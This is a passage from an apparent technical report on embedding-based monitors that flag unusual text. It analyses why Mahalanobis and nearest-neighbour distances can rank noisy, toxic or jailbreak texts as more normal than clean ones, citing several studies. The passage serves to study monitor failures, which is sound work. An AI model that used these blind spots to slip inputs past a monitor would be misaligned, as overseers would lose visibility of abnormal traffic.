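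In one case the SOL distance fell as the damage increased. The encoder was NeoBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and the noise was repeated copies of the marker that BERT-type models place at the start of a text, inserted between words as a literal string. When the number of insertions rose from 20% to 50% of the number of words, the squared distance fell 11%, from 2,321.64 to 2,060.10. This is limited evidence that heavier noise can look more normal, because it concerns one encoder and one unusual kind of noise. A BERT-type tokenizer may also read the inserted string as its own special marker, which wouldn't happen with a typo. And since SOL compares whole collections of unpooled vectors, the Mahalanobis and KNN distances might not fall too. With four general language models, from GPT-2 Large to the 7-billion-parameter Dream, the SOL distance rose at every step for both shuffling and insertion.

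Evidence also suggests that commercial embedding models react to surface changes. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) compared long documents with three other versions of each: one with surface damage such as typos or synonyms, a summary, and one with a changed meaning, for example through negation. They counted a case as correct if the original's embedding was most similar to that of the version with surface damage, less similar to the summary's, and least similar to that of the version with a changed meaning. Five commercial models got between 1.1% and 31.9% of the cases right. Goel and colleagues describe the models as brittle, but the low scores may have another cause. A long document with one negated sentence keeps nearly all its original words, so a model may place it closer to the original than the summary and fail the test without reacting to typos at all. Their search test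 provides stronger evidence, because the models kept only 39% to 46% of their search quality on damaged documents. That damage included inserted and deleted passages as well as typos, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of character noise either.

An older method shows that robustness to one kind of noise needn't extend to another. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) built word vectors for Facebook posts from each word's similarity in spelling to a fixed list of words, so that misspellings would stay close to the original. They compared it with FastText, an earlier method that averages vectors for short character sequences. On a scale where 1 is the average distance between two random words, hitting neighbouring keys moved a word from the posts by 0.015 with the new method and 0.230 with FastText. But when random spaces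 split the words, the new method moved them further than FastText did, by 0.502 compared with 0.320. For split words from an English dictionary, the new method's figure was 1.036, so the average vector of the pieces was about as far from the original word as a random word would be. Tao and colleagues found a similar limit in current encoders, where training on misspelt text helped only against character noise.

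### Dilution by averaging

Even if a typo moves some token vectors a long way, averaging them with the undamaged ones reduces the effect on the embedding. We can calculate the reduction under simple assumptions.

Suppose every text has n tokens whose vectors are independent, with the same mean and with variance σ² in each dimension. Averaging n independent numbers divides their variance by n, so the embedding of a clean text has variance σ²/n in each dimension. As in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, each dimension adds 1 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance. In 768 dimensions, clean texts therefore have squared distances of about 768, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768) ≈ 39 if the embeddings are roughly Gaussian.

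Now noise displaces m of the n token vectors, each by a length δ. The embedding moves by the sum of the displacements divided by n. How long that sum is depends on their directions:

- If the directions are random, the displacements partly cancel. The expected squared length of the sum is mδ², so the embedding moves by a squared distance of mδ²/n².
- If all the displacements point the same way, they add up. The squared length of the sum is m²δ², and the embedding moves by a squared distance of m²δ²/n².

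Dividing by the variance σ²/n gives the expected rise in the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is mδ²/(nσ²) if the damaged tokens move in random directions and m²δ²/(nσ²) if they all move in the same direction. With 50 tokens and δ²/σ² = 100, so that each damaged token moves by ten standard deviations, the expected rises are 2m and 2m².

| Displaced tokens | Random directions | Common direction |
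|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 25 of 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

A rise of 10 is small next to the standard deviation of 39. If the threshold lets 95% of clean texts pass, about 8% of the texts with five randomly displaced tokens would exceed it. For a service with 1,000 messages a day, all damaged in this way, alerts would rise from 50 to about 80 a day. That increase is within the uncertainty of a threshold set on only 200 texts. A rise of 50 would push about 35% of the texts over the threshold, and a rise of 1,250 would push virtually all of them over.

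One damaged token adds 12.5 to the squared distance of an 8-token request, but only 2 to that of a 50-token message. If a fixed share of the tokens is damaged, the rise in squared distance doesn't depend on text length when the shifts point in random directions, but it grows in proportion to length when they share a common direction. Scattered typos that produce many different fragments are probably closer to the random case, while a scanner that keeps inserting the same wrong character is closer to the common one.

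Research on clean text also suggests that direction matters. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) breaks the token vectors of a small sentence encoder into recurring components. Whether a component survived averaging depended on how closely its direction matched the mean's, and a few components dominated the final embedding.

Kornhardt and colleagues' results for mean-pooled embeddings fit this picture, though they didn't set out to test it. They used MAUVE, which sorts the embeddings of two collections into clusters and compares how many from each collection fall into each cluster. The score is close to 1 when the collections are alike and close to 0 when they differ. Inserting copies of the same string reduced it from 0.97 to 0.47 at 5% and to 0.06 at 10%. Shuffling 5% of the words reduced it only to 0.96. Shuffling adds no new words, so it doesn't obviously move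 the embeddings in a common direction. Averaging therefore doesn't hide every kind of noise. With the repeated string, the score was so close to its minimum at 10% that it could hardly be used to distinguish moderate from severe damage.

Averaging also discards how widely the token vectors spread around their mean. Two texts can have the same average even if one text's vectors all lie near that point and the other's lie far from it on opposite sides. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar averages but different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT but only 0.029 and 0.018 for E5 and GTE, two contrastively trained encoders derived from it. Most of the other trained encoders also scored lower than the models they came from, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2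 scored higher, at 0.313 compared with 0.242. The pairs consisted of different clean texts, so a low score doesn't show that an average preserves traces of noise.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The dilution formula is an idealisation because it treats token vectors as independent. Models use attention to take each token's context into account, which makes every vector depend on others. This dependence has several effects on the distance, and they don't all change it in the same direction.

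First, damage to some tokens also changes the vectors of others. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the tokens in either the first or the last 5% of each text, or about 1% of all tokens. In the language model OLMo-2-1B, each token can draw only on earlier ones. Damage at the start raised its SOL distance from 0.870 to 2.048 because it affected the vectors of all the later tokens, while damage at the end raised it only to 0.913. Dream uses context from both sides, and its distance rose about equally in both cases, from 2.493 to 4.496 for damage at the start and to 4.621 for damage at the end.

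Shuffling gives further evidence that this spread remains after averaging. When Kornhardt and colleagues compared only the averages of GPT-2 Large's token vectors, shuffling selected words made the distance between the two collections 10.7 times as large as for clean text. If token vectors didn't depend on context or position, shuffling would have left each text's average almost unchanged.

Attention can spread the effect of a typo from one token's vector to many. Suppose a typo moves one vector out of 50 by ten standard deviations and leaves the others alone. By the formula, the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 2. If the typo instead moves all 50 vectors by two standard deviations in the same direction, the squared distance rises by 200. How far the effect spreads depends on the encoder. In an encoder trained to ignore typos, the context may also move the damaged vectors back towards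 their normal positions.

Second, attention makes the tokens of a clean text resemble each other, which can hide noise. Hara and colleagues found that the token vectors of contrastively trained encoders concentrate within each text. If every text has its own centre, averaging its tokens can't remove the differences between the centres. If the centres have a variance of 0.1σ² in each dimension, the variance of the embedding is 0.12σ² instead of 0.02σ², and every rise in the table shrinks to a sixth. A rise of 10 becomes 1.7 and a rise of 1,250 becomes 208, while the standard deviation of the clean scores remains about 39.

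Not all encoders average their token vectors. Two of the nine models that Tao and colleagues tested, both from the BGE family, use the vector of a marker at the start of the text as the embedding. When words were missing, their scores fell at nearly the same rate as those of the other seven, so the final averaging step can't be the main reason for the mild response. Other models use the vector of the last token, and some weight the tokens by learned importance (attention pooling). With the last token of GPT-2 Large as the embedding, the effect depends heavily on where the damage is. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced ten tokens in texts of up to 256 tokens and measured the distance between collections. The distance was 0.97 for clean text and rose to 2.55 when the damage was at the start, 3.75 in the middle and 23.92 at the end.

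The formula also assumes that noise leaves the number of tokens unchanged. If ten of 50 tokens disappear, the average covers fewer vectors and varies more. The expected squared distance from a reference set of 50-token texts becomes 768 × 50/40 = 960, even if each remaining token is ordinary. That rise of 192 is larger than all but one of the rises in the table. Noise that breaks words into extra tokens has the opposite effect.

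The most important assumption is that noise adds a displacement that doesn't depend on the original token vector. A typo can instead replace the vector with that of another ordinary token. Suppose typos replace 25 of the 50 vectors with new ones drawn independently from the same distribution as clean tokens. The embedding then moves by about 3.9 standard deviations of a single token, compared with 1 for the 25 randomly displaced tokens in the table. But the new embedding has the same distribution as a clean one, so the expected rise in the Mahalanobis distance is zero.

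## Why can a corrupted text score as normal?

A corrupted text can score as normal, or as more normal than a clean one, depending on where the clean text's embedding started and which direction the noise moves it.

### Moves along wide directions

Take one eigenvector of the reference covariance matrix, with variance λ, and let z be a clean embedding's position along it, measured from the mean. This direction contributes z²/λ to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If noise moves the embedding by δ along it, the contribution becomes

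(z + δ)²/λ = z²/λ + 2zδ/λ + δ²/λ

The last term is never negative, but it is small when λ is large. Suppose the reference messages range from terse to formal, which gives one direction a variance of 25, while another direction has a variance of 0.25. Ignoring the middle term for now, a move of length 5 adds 1 to the squared distance along the wide direction and 100 along the narrow one. The squared distances of clean texts in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 39, so a rise of 100 would stand out but a rise of 1 would not.

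The reference set determines which directions are wide. Suppose a certain scanning error always moves an embedding by 5 along the narrow direction, and 10% of the reference texts already contain it. The mean shifts by 0.5 and the variance rises from 0.25 to 2.5. The expected gap in squared Mahalanobis distance between damaged and clean texts then falls from 100 to 8, so a monitor with this reference set would barely register more scans with the same error.

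Janiak and colleagues found that, in image models, two properties of the reference embeddings tracked how well Mahalanobis scores worked. One was how the variance within each class is distributed over directions. The other was the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around a given point.

The middle term, 2zδ/λ, is negative when the embedding moves towards the mean. If the move doesn't depend on the text's starting position, this term averages to zero and the expected distance can't fall. Wide directions can therefore hide noise, but noisy texts can be closer to the mean than clean ones on average only if the move depends on the starting position. For example, when typos replace half of a text's token vectors with other ordinary ones, the embedding loses part of its original offset from the mean, and on average the negative middle term exactly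 cancels the positive last term. If the pull towards the mean is stronger than that, the corrupted texts end up closer to the mean than the clean ones.

### A centre farther away, a group closer in

We can see how this works by treating the corrupted texts as a group with its own mean, ν. Let μ be the reference mean and Σ⁻¹ the inverse of the reference covariance matrix. For each corrupted embedding x,

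x − μ = (x − ν) + (ν − μ)

Putting this into the squared Mahalanobis distance gives three terms:

(x − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − ν) + 2(x − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)

Now average over the group. The deviations x − ν average to zero by the definition of a mean, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the same for every text. What remains is

mean squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread of the group around its centre

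where the spread is the average of the first term. This identity holds for any group with finite variance, Gaussian or not.

Suppose embeddings have 100 dimensions, scaled so that clean texts have mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, with no correlations. The mean squared distance of clean texts from the reference mean is then their total variance, 100. If noise moves the centre to a squared distance of 20 but reduces the variance to 0.7 per dimension, the corrupted texts have a mean squared distance of 20 + 70 = 90. They are closer to the reference mean on average than clean texts are, even though their centre has moved away from it.

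The AUROC also depends on how much the distances vary. If both groups are Gaussian, the squared distances have a variance of 2 × 100 = 200 for clean texts and 2 × 100 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.7 × 20 = 154 for corrupted ones. The squared distance of a random corrupted text minus that of a random clean one has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of √354 ≈ 18.8. If we treat this difference as normally distributed, it is positive about 30% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.30.

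An alarm would perform even worse than one would expect from this number. The threshold that flags 5% of clean texts is about 124, and only about 0.5% of the corrupted texts exceed it. If all 1,000 of a service's daily messages became corrupted in this way, alerts would fall from 50 a day to about five. Scoring each text separately discards the shift in the day's average embedding, which would still reveal the change. That average would lie at a squared distance of about 20, compared with about 0.1 on a clean day.

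In this example, the ranking of the averages flips when the variance falls below 0.8. Noise could plausibly reduce it that far by breaking words into more tokens, since an average over more tokens varies less. Character noise of 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words. If each damaged word splits from one token into two, a text of 50 tokens grows to about 70 and, under the independence assumptions of the dilution calculation, keeps about 70% of its variance. But the variance falls less if each text's tokens cluster around their own centre, as they do in contrastively trained encoders.

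Noise could also bring the vectors of a group of texts closer together by destroying what distinguishes the texts. If typos make a baggage complaint and a flight change request equally unreadable, the encoder may compute similar vectors for both.

### Toxic and ironic texts that rank backwards

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found groups of real texts with a farther centre, a tighter spread and a reversed ranking. The abnormal texts were toxic, hateful or ironic, with no added noise.

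For each text, Saghir computed nine numbers that summarise how the vectors inside a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, change from layer to layer. One, for example, measures how much the token vectors turn in the later layers. The score was the Mahalanobis distance from these nine numbers to their mean over 200 to 250 normal texts, so it did not use pooled embeddings. Each of the four main tasks had normal and abnormal texts of one type. The abnormal texts were toxic chatbot conversations, hateful tweets, jailbreak prompts (which try to get round a model's safety rules) and spam text messages.

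Saghir first checked whether the scores only reflected length, since the average spam message had 2.34 times as many tokens as the average ordinary one. Saghir sorted the texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each bin, which removed most of that difference. One comparison score, which uses the spread of the token vectors and their movement between layers, then fell from an AUROC of 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks, so its apparent success had come largely from differences in length. On spam, the nine-number distance changed little (from 0.828 to 0.848), and another comparison score rose from 0.528 to 0.805. The matched spam sample kept only 30% of the texts, so these results apply only to lengths that both kinds of message share.

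Length is harder to control in an experiment with noise, because noise changes the number of tokens. Matching clean and noisy texts on token count after the noise is added would remove part of the effect being studied. If they are matched on original length instead, that effect remains, but a score could then separate the texts only because their token counts differ. The experimenter has to decide whether to include the effect of noise on token count.

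Length didn't explain the reversals. On matched hateful and ordinary tweets that weren't used to choose the nine numbers, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444 (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.492). A linear classifier, which learns a weight for each number from labelled examples, reached 0.644 on the same tweets with the same nine numbers. On toxic conversations the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance 0.457, though the interval for the distance included chance. The nine numbers therefore contained information that separated the two groups, but the distance tended to rank the tweets backward. Reversing that ranking would give an AUROC of only 0.556, so the distance also lost some of the information the classifier used.

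The identity shows where the reversal came from. The mean squared distance has two terms, and "centre" and "spread" in the table are the differences in those terms between the abnormal and normal texts. For scale, the reference texts have a mean squared distance of about 9.

| Abnormal texts | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
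| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

The centres of all four abnormal groups were farther from the reference mean. The toxic and hateful groups were also less spread out, which more than offset the greater distance of their centres.

For the last column, Saghir kept the abnormal group's centre fixed and scaled every point's distance from it by the same factor, so that the group's spread equalled that of the normal texts. A factor of about 1.12 raised the AUROC for hateful tweets above 0.5, although the confidence interval still included chance. For spam, the same procedure pulled the points inwards and lowered the AUROC, because the large spread of the spam messages had been helping to detect them. The procedure can't be used as a fix, because it requires knowing which texts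 are abnormal and moves points to positions that perhaps no text would produce.

Equal spread doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the AUROC for toxic comments was 0.467. Equalising the spread made their mean squared distance exceed that of the normal comments, but raised the AUROC only to 0.488. The identity applies only to the mean, which a few very distant comments can raise without much effect on the AUROC, the share of toxic-normal pairs in which the toxic comment is farther away.

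There is fairly good evidence that these reversals aren't a fluke. Saghir fixed the procedure before scoring the Civil Comments test set and a set of ironic tweets. Both AUROCs were below chance (0.435 for irony), with intervals that exclude 0.5. An earlier round on Civil Comments had been inconclusive. On the four main tasks, across five language models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, 19 of the 20 AUROCs fell on the same side of 0.5 as with the original model.

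None of ten further datasets showed a clear reversal, meaning an AUROC clearly below chance. Five had an AUROC clearly above chance, and five were inconclusive. In DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries, the abnormal group was tighter by 1.3, but its centre was farther away by 9.4, and the AUROC was 0.792. A tighter group therefore scores as more normal only if its centre hasn't moved far.

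The covariance matrix can also determine whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5. For jailbreaks, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with a Euclidean one on standardised features lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.421. Both numbers are imprecise because there were only 18 matched texts of each kind.

### From toxic texts to noisy ones

The identity holds for every group of texts, including noisy ones. Saghir found that, in real text, a group's centre can lie farther away while its members score as more normal. Typos or missing words may have this effect on pooled embeddings, but that is still a conjecture. Saghir tested neither, and doesn't claim to know why the toxic and ironic groups were tighter. A researcher can check the conjecture for a given encoder by computing both terms for clean texts and for damaged copies of them.

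Mahalanobis distance has also scored corrupted data as more normal than clean data outside text. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied the distance to the features of a classifier of brain recordings. The distance did worse than chance at detecting recordings whose slow components had been removed by a high-pass filter. It did better than the paper's other classifier-based scores when the corruption was resampling, shuffling the channels or changing the reference electrode. Removing part of the signal might make the recordings more alike and their features more tightly clustered, but this is a guess.

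### Shorter vectors

A group also becomes tighter when its vectors get shorter. If the reference mean is at the origin, multiplying an embedding by 0.9 multiplies its squared distance from the mean by 0.81.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, explain how training can produce short vectors for ambiguous images. LeJEPA trains image encoders without labels, penalizing the encoder when it places altered views of the same image, such as crops and blurred copies, far apart. The vectors for views of an ambiguous image tend to point in different directions, and the distance between two vectors at a fixed angle is proportional to their length, so shortening them reduces the penalty. Another part of the training keeps the vectors from all shrinking together, so ambiguous images end up with short vectors and clear images with long ones.

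Das and Chaudhari then used a short vector as a warning sign. They corrupted ImageNet photographs and scored them with an encoder trained with PolarReg, their variant of the method.

| Damage to the image | AUROC when a short vector counts as abnormal |
|---|---|
| Averaging over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.99 |
| Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 0.90 |
| Strong blur | 0.76 |
| Mild blur | 0.50 |
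| Half the contrast | 0.50 |

They suggest that mild blur and reduced contrast left no trace because training had made the encoder insensitive to such changes.

Heavy damage is the worrying case for a Mahalanobis monitor. PolarReg pushes the embeddings towards a distribution with a mean near zero and nearly the same variance in every direction. For such a distribution, the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean is almost the same as the vector's length, so shorter vectors would look more normal. If training met its target exactly, using a Mahalanobis score would change the AUROC from 0.99 to about 0.01. Das and Chaudhari didn't test a Mahalanobis score, so this is an inference from their result.

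*Mahalanobis++* (2025) directly tests the link between vector length and distance, again on images. With the image model SwinV2-B, the score correlated strongly with vector length, and OOD images with short vectors went undetected. Shortening the OOD vectors made detection worse, and lengthening them made it better.

Noise could also shorten a text embedding that averages token vectors, if it makes those vectors less alike. If the token vectors have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is c, the squared length of the average over n tokens is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c. With 50 tokens, a fall in c from 0.5 to 0.3 shortens the embedding from 0.71 to 0.56.

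But a shorter vector is closer to the reference mean only if that mean is near the origin. If all the reference embeddings share a long common component, shortening a vector moves it away from the mean. The deep KNN score doesn't depend on vector length, so this mechanism can't affect it.

### One mean for several clusters

The label-free Mahalanobis score uses a single mean, which can fall in the empty space between clusters, and noise may move texts there. Suppose half of an airline's messages lie around −3 along one direction and half around +3, with a variance of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is then 0 and the variance is 10. An ordinary message adds 1 on average to the squared distance along this direction. A garbled message that could belong to either cluster, and so lies around 0, also with a variance of 1, adds only 0.1 on average. The AUROC along this direction alone would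 be about 0.03. If each cluster had its own mean, a message at 0 would be three standard deviations from both means.

One such direction out of 768 would make little difference, but the means of 150 classes can differ along as many as 149 directions. If 90% of the variance along each of these lies between classes, texts that retain no information about their class have a mean squared distance of about 634, compared with 768 for clean texts. In terms of the identity, the distance falls because their spread has shrunk while their centre has not moved.

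*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) calls the assumption of a single cluster the main drawback of the Mahalanobis distance for text generators. A classifier has labelled classes that can each have a mean, but a translation model has no such classes. As a failure case, the paper plots embeddings from a translation model's encoder. They form several clusters, but the score uses one mean for all of them.

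Darrin and colleagues' measurements show that using a single mean doesn't always ruin the score. In tests on the models of that time, the distance had an average AUROC of 0.92 when the input language changed, 0.84 when a dialogue system received unfamiliar kinds of conversation, and 0.78 when the subject changed, for example to medical or legal texts. It was clearly behind their best detector, which uses the model's output probabilities, only when the subject changed, where that detector reached 0.86. These inputs may have landed outside all the clusters. Damaged text is more likely to score as normal if the damage moves it into the gaps between clusters, but Darrin and colleagues didn't test that.

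### Too few reference texts

A small reference set distorts Mahalanobis distance even when the embeddings form a single, perfectly Gaussian cluster. If the embeddings have 768 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, a covariance matrix estimated from 2,000 texts will, by chance, have variances from about 0.14 to about 2.6. The same shift then adds about 18 times as much to the squared distance in the lowest-variance direction as in the highest-variance direction. With 20,000 texts, the estimates range from about 0.65 to 1.43.

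Errors in the estimated covariance add random variation to the scores. The gap between clean texts and texts shifted in a random direction can be measured in standard deviations of the score. For Gaussian data with d dimensions and n reference texts, estimating the covariance multiplies this gap by roughly √(1 − d/n). With 768 dimensions, the factor is 0.98 for 20,000 reference texts, 0.78 for 2,000 and 0.2 for 800. The gap disappears when n falls to d.

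A simulation by Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, matches this calculation. They drew 1,000 training points for each of two classes in 2,000 dimensions, so they estimated the shared covariance matrix from as many points as dimensions. The outliers lay eight standard deviations from the centre of the nearer class, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis distance came closer to the local outlier factor's performance. A robust covariance estimator, designed to ignore outliers, didn't help, because it made new points from the training distribution look even more distant than the ordinary estimate did.

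Estimation error alone pushes the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it, and matters less when the damage is extreme. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues found that outliers shifted by 32 standard deviations were clearly more distant than normal points despite the poor estimate. With real image features, the Mahalanobis distance perfectly separated pure random noise from ordinary photographs but was much weaker on photographs of unfamiliar objects. By analogy, random strings of characters should be easier to detect than a message with three typos.

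The amount of data needed also depends on the version of the score. In tests on text, *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that shrinking the training set hurt the marginal version, which ignores class labels, less than the others. All the Mahalanobis versions still outperformed Euclidean distance by a wide margin, so with those older encoders, using even an imperfect covariance estimate was better than using none.

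### Dense regions and nearest neighbours

A garbled message in the gap between two clusters has no close neighbours, so its KNN score is high even though its label-free Mahalanobis distance is low. But the KNN distance depends on how densely the reference texts fill the region around a message, so noise can lower the score by moving a message from a sparse region to a dense one.

In the earlier example, the reference set has only 30 messages about travelling with pets, so a clean message about a pet scores high if k = 50. Suppose the set also has thousands of general requests such as "I need help with my booking". If typos destroy the words that identify the subject, the encoder may place the message among the general requests, where its fiftieth neighbour is close, and the damaged message then gets a lower score than the clean one.

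The size of this effect depends on the local intrinsic dimensionality m, which is the number of directions in which the data vary around a point. The distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to the density raised to the power −1/m. In a region with ten times the density, the distance is 21% shorter when m = 10 and only 2% shorter when m = 100. The distances also vary less when m is large, so even a 2% difference can affect the ranking.

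A tighter group can also mislead KNN. In the 100-dimensional example, the reference texts thin out equally in all directions from the mean, so a text closer to the mean generally has closer neighbours. Plain KNN would therefore also score the corrupted texts as more normal than clean ones. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the reference texts are spread evenly over all directions, so no direction is more normal than any other and the AUROC should be close to 0.5.

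Saghir also measured KNN scores, and some were reversed. On ironic tweets, the average distance to the ten nearest reference texts, computed from the same nine numbers, had an AUROC of 0.415. In another test, closer to an ordinary text monitor, Saghir averaged the token vectors of the model's last layer into an embedding and used the cosine distance to ten neighbours. On toxic conversations the AUROC was 0.302, from 62 texts of each kind, a stronger reversal than the Mahalanobis distance showed on the same texts. The same KNN score reached 0.891 on spam, and 0.904 on OOD sports news when the reference set was world news. Saghir didn't measure how dense the reference set was around the toxic conversations, so a dense region is only one possible explanation for their low scores.

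## What happens when the scores are tested on noisy text?

Noise can raise or lower either distance, so only an experiment can show its effect with a particular encoder. A good test would be to damage copies of held-out clean texts at several rates (say 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the characters or words), embed both versions with the monitor's encoder and pooling, and compute the AUROC of damaged against clean texts at each rate. If the AUROC climbs steadily from 0.5, the monitor can detect damage once there is enough of it. If it dips below 0.5 first, light damage makes texts look more normal. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 damaged texts, an AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by only about ±0.025, so even a mild dip would be detectable.

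A limited literature search found no study that measures how either distance changes as the noise rate in text rises, though one may exist. It also found no test of the KNN distance on noisy text. The direct evidence on Mahalanobis distance comes from three papers published between 2021 and 2023, all about models that are now old.

Other research has tested graded levels of noise, but with scores other than distance. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which concerns classifiers of mental-health posts, damages each character with a probability of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, by deletion, insertion, substitution or swapping. This noise is heavy, since a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one error at the lowest rate and a 76% chance at the highest. All the classifiers became less accurate as the noise increased, but the paper scores inputs by the model's uncertainty, which doesn't necessarily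 increase with their distance from the training data. Methods for generating the noise needed to test distance scores already exist. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) lists ways to drop, swap, repeat and mistype characters, and to introduce word-level errors.

### Shuffled tokens

The most encouraging result for the Mahalanobis distance comes from Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*. They randomly shuffled the tokens of each source text and tried to tell the shuffled texts from ordinary ones. The models were mBART for translation, BART for summaries and T5 for question answering, all from around 2020. The main score was the label-free Mahalanobis distance, computed on the average of the token vectors from the encoder's last layer.

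In translation from English to German and to Russian, the AUROC was very close to its maximum. In question answering, the distance was clearly the best of the scores compared. In summarization, the best score was always a Mahalanobis distance, computed from either the encoder's or the decoder's vectors.

A shuffled text contains exactly the same tokens as the original, so the distance must reflect how the encoder processed the wrong word order. But a complete shuffle is extreme damage, so a near-perfect result on shuffled text is weak evidence that the distance would detect a message like "change flight my to Friday", in which a customer has swapped only two words. The three models also weren't contrastively trained embedding models, which respond weakly to light shuffling according to Kornhardt and colleagues' measurements.

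### Random words

Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Distance to Modelled Embedding*, found almost the opposite with another kind of token noise. They used a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers, to label each word's part of speech. They trained it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with such labels, and tested it on two kinds of OOD text, tweets and phrases of random words from the training vocabulary. Every word in the random phrases was familiar, but the sequence was meaningless.

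They made one vector per text by taking the largest value across all tokens in each of the 128 dimensions. They then compared their own distance, DIME, with several others. DIME finds the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the training embeddings and measures only how far a text lies outside the space they span. The others were the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean, two versions with class means, and one restricted to the high-variance directions that DIME ignores.

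All of these distances detected the tweets with a PR-AUC of at least 87%. On random words, DIME reached 59% and none of the others exceeded 50%. Averaging the token vectors instead of taking the largest values gave similar results on tweets and slightly worse ones on random words.

PR-AUC is roughly the share of flagged texts that are really OOD, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike AUROC, its chance level equals the share of OOD texts in the test, so a value of 50% is chance if half the texts are OOD but worse than chance if two-thirds are. The result shows poor detection, but it can't alone establish that the ranking is reversed.

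Sjögren and Trygg also scored every token separately. DIME and the restricted Mahalanobis distance reliably detected random words token by token, but detected them poorly after pooling. For tweets, the plain Mahalanobis distance failed completely on single tokens but worked well on pooled vectors. Both results fit the dilution calculation for averages. If the words of a tweet all differ from newspaper English in a similar way, their displacements add up when pooled. Random words may displace the vectors in many different directions, so their displacements largely cancel.

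The two papers' results don't really conflict, because the papers differ in their models (large transformers and a small recurrent network), their noisy text (shuffled real sentences and words drawn at random) and the measures they report. Pooling is less likely to explain the difference, since averaging didn't fix the recurrent network's results. Another possible explanation is that a tagger needs little more than each word and its neighbours, so its vectors carry less information than a translation model's about whether a whole sentence makes sense, but neither paper tested this.

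### Words chosen to fool a classifier

More tests have used deliberate attacks. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from four attack methods, four datasets and four classifiers. These attacks generally find the words that matter most to the classifier's prediction and replace them with similar words until the prediction changes. The attacked text should still mean the same to a human reader. Most of the attacks also reject replacements that change the sentence's embedding too much.

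Yoo and colleagues tested detection on two of the classifiers, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). They took the vector that enters the final classification layer and fitted a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean and covariance. They scored each text by its likelihood under the Gaussian for its predicted class. Within a class, ranking texts by this likelihood is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance.

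The covariance matrices were badly conditioned, meaning that the largest and smallest variances differed enormously. In some directions the variance was only around 10⁻¹². Moving just 0.001 in such a direction adds 0.001²/10⁻¹², or one million, to the squared distance, which should total about 768 for a clean text in 768 dimensions. Tiny numerical errors can therefore dominate the distance. Outliers in the training data further distorted the means and covariances.

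Their remedy, robust density estimation, works as follows:

1. Embed a sample of 8,000 training texts.
2. Reduce the vectors to 100 dimensions with kernel PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance after a transformation that can capture curved patterns.
3. For each class, find the slightly more than half of the texts that form the most compact cloud, and estimate the mean and covariance from those alone.
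4. Score each new text by its likelihood under the Gaussian of its predicted class.

The table gives the range of AUROCs, in per cent, across the attacks on each dataset. "Plain" is the ordinary estimate and "robust" is the four-step estimate.

| Texts (median length in words) | BERT, plain | BERT, robust | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (161) | 92.4–95.3 | 95.2–98.7 | 93.1–95.3 | 97.2–99.0 |
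| Yelp restaurant reviews (152) | 66.5–67.5 | 94.9–96.4 | 94.5–96.3 | 95.3–97.0 |
| AG-News headlines (44) | 92.0–93.5 | 95.4–97.5 | 91.2–94.1 | 93.9–96.0 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences (16) | 76.8–79.8 | 81.0–87.7 | 77.9–84.4 | 80.6–90.4 |

The robust estimate beat the plain one in all 30 combinations and had the highest AUROC of any method in 29. Where Yoo and colleagues also tested kernel PCA without the other change, it usually accounted for most of the gain. For one attack on film reviews classified by BERT, the AUROC was 94.5% with the plain estimate, 96.8% with kernel PCA alone and 97.7% with both changes.

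On Yelp, the plain estimate's performance depended heavily on the encoder. With the same reviews and four attacks, it worked well on RoBERTa's vectors but poorly on BERT's.

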